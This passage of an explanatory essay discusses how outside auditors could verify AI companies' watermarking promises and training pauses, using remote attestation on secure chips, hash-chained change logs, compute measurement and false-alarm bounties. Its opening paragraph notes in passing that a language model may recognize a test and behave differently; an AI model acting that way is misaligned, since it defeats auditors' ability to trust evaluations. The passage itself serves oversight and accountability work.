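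Watermarking commitments are most comparable to other promises about what a company's products do, such as a promise that a chatbot will refuse certain requests. Researchers can sample those products too, and they face the same questions about coverage, unannounced changes and special treatment for testers. But a language model may also recognize a test and behave differently because of it, while the software that adds a watermark follows fixed rules.

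### Tools that watermark checks could borrow

Brundage and colleagues included several mechanisms in their survey that none of the watermark checks described so far uses. One is secure hardware. Some chips can produce a signed statement of which software they are running, a technique called remote attestation. Applied to a watermark, it could work like this:

1. An auditor inspects the software that chooses the model's words, including how it assigns keys, and records a fingerprint of the approved version.
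2. The company runs that version on secure chips.
3. The chips sign a statement containing the fingerprint of the software in use.
4. The auditor checks the signatures at irregular times and compares the fingerprints.

This would help determine whether the company has added a second signal that identifies the user, because the auditor would have seen the software that produced the text. Even a blind audit combined with cryptographic proofs leaves that question open. The method would still depend on the chips being secure, the auditor understanding the code, and all of the company's traffic passing through those chips.

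Audit trails are simpler. A company could log every change to its watermark, such as a new key, a new setting, or turning it on or off for a model, and include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. If it gave an auditor the latest fingerprint every day, it couldn't alter earlier entries without the auditor noticing, because the later fingerprints would no longer match. Google won't say when it turned on the watermark for each Gemini model. An auditor could find out from such a log without Google publishing its key. The log would not prove that the entries were true when the company wrote them.

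Brundage and colleagues' idea of measuring computing power precisely is more useful for verifying a pause in training than anything in the watermark research. An inspector could compare a company's chips, electricity use and job records before and during the pause. Electricity use alone wouldn't be enough, because it would hardly change if OpenAI kept its word but moved its idle training chips to answering ChatGPT users. The inspector would need records that distinguish training from ordinary use, and a reliable count of the company's chips to make sure none were running elsewhere.

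Brundage and colleagues also discuss bounties, which would suit watermarks particularly well. A company could pay anyone who shows that its detector flags an essay published before the company's first model existed, since such a flag would be indisputably wrong. To take part, the public would need access to at least a limited yes-or-no detector. With enough entries, even a good detector would produce some false alarms, so the company would have to publish the number of texts checked as well as the number of prizes paid.
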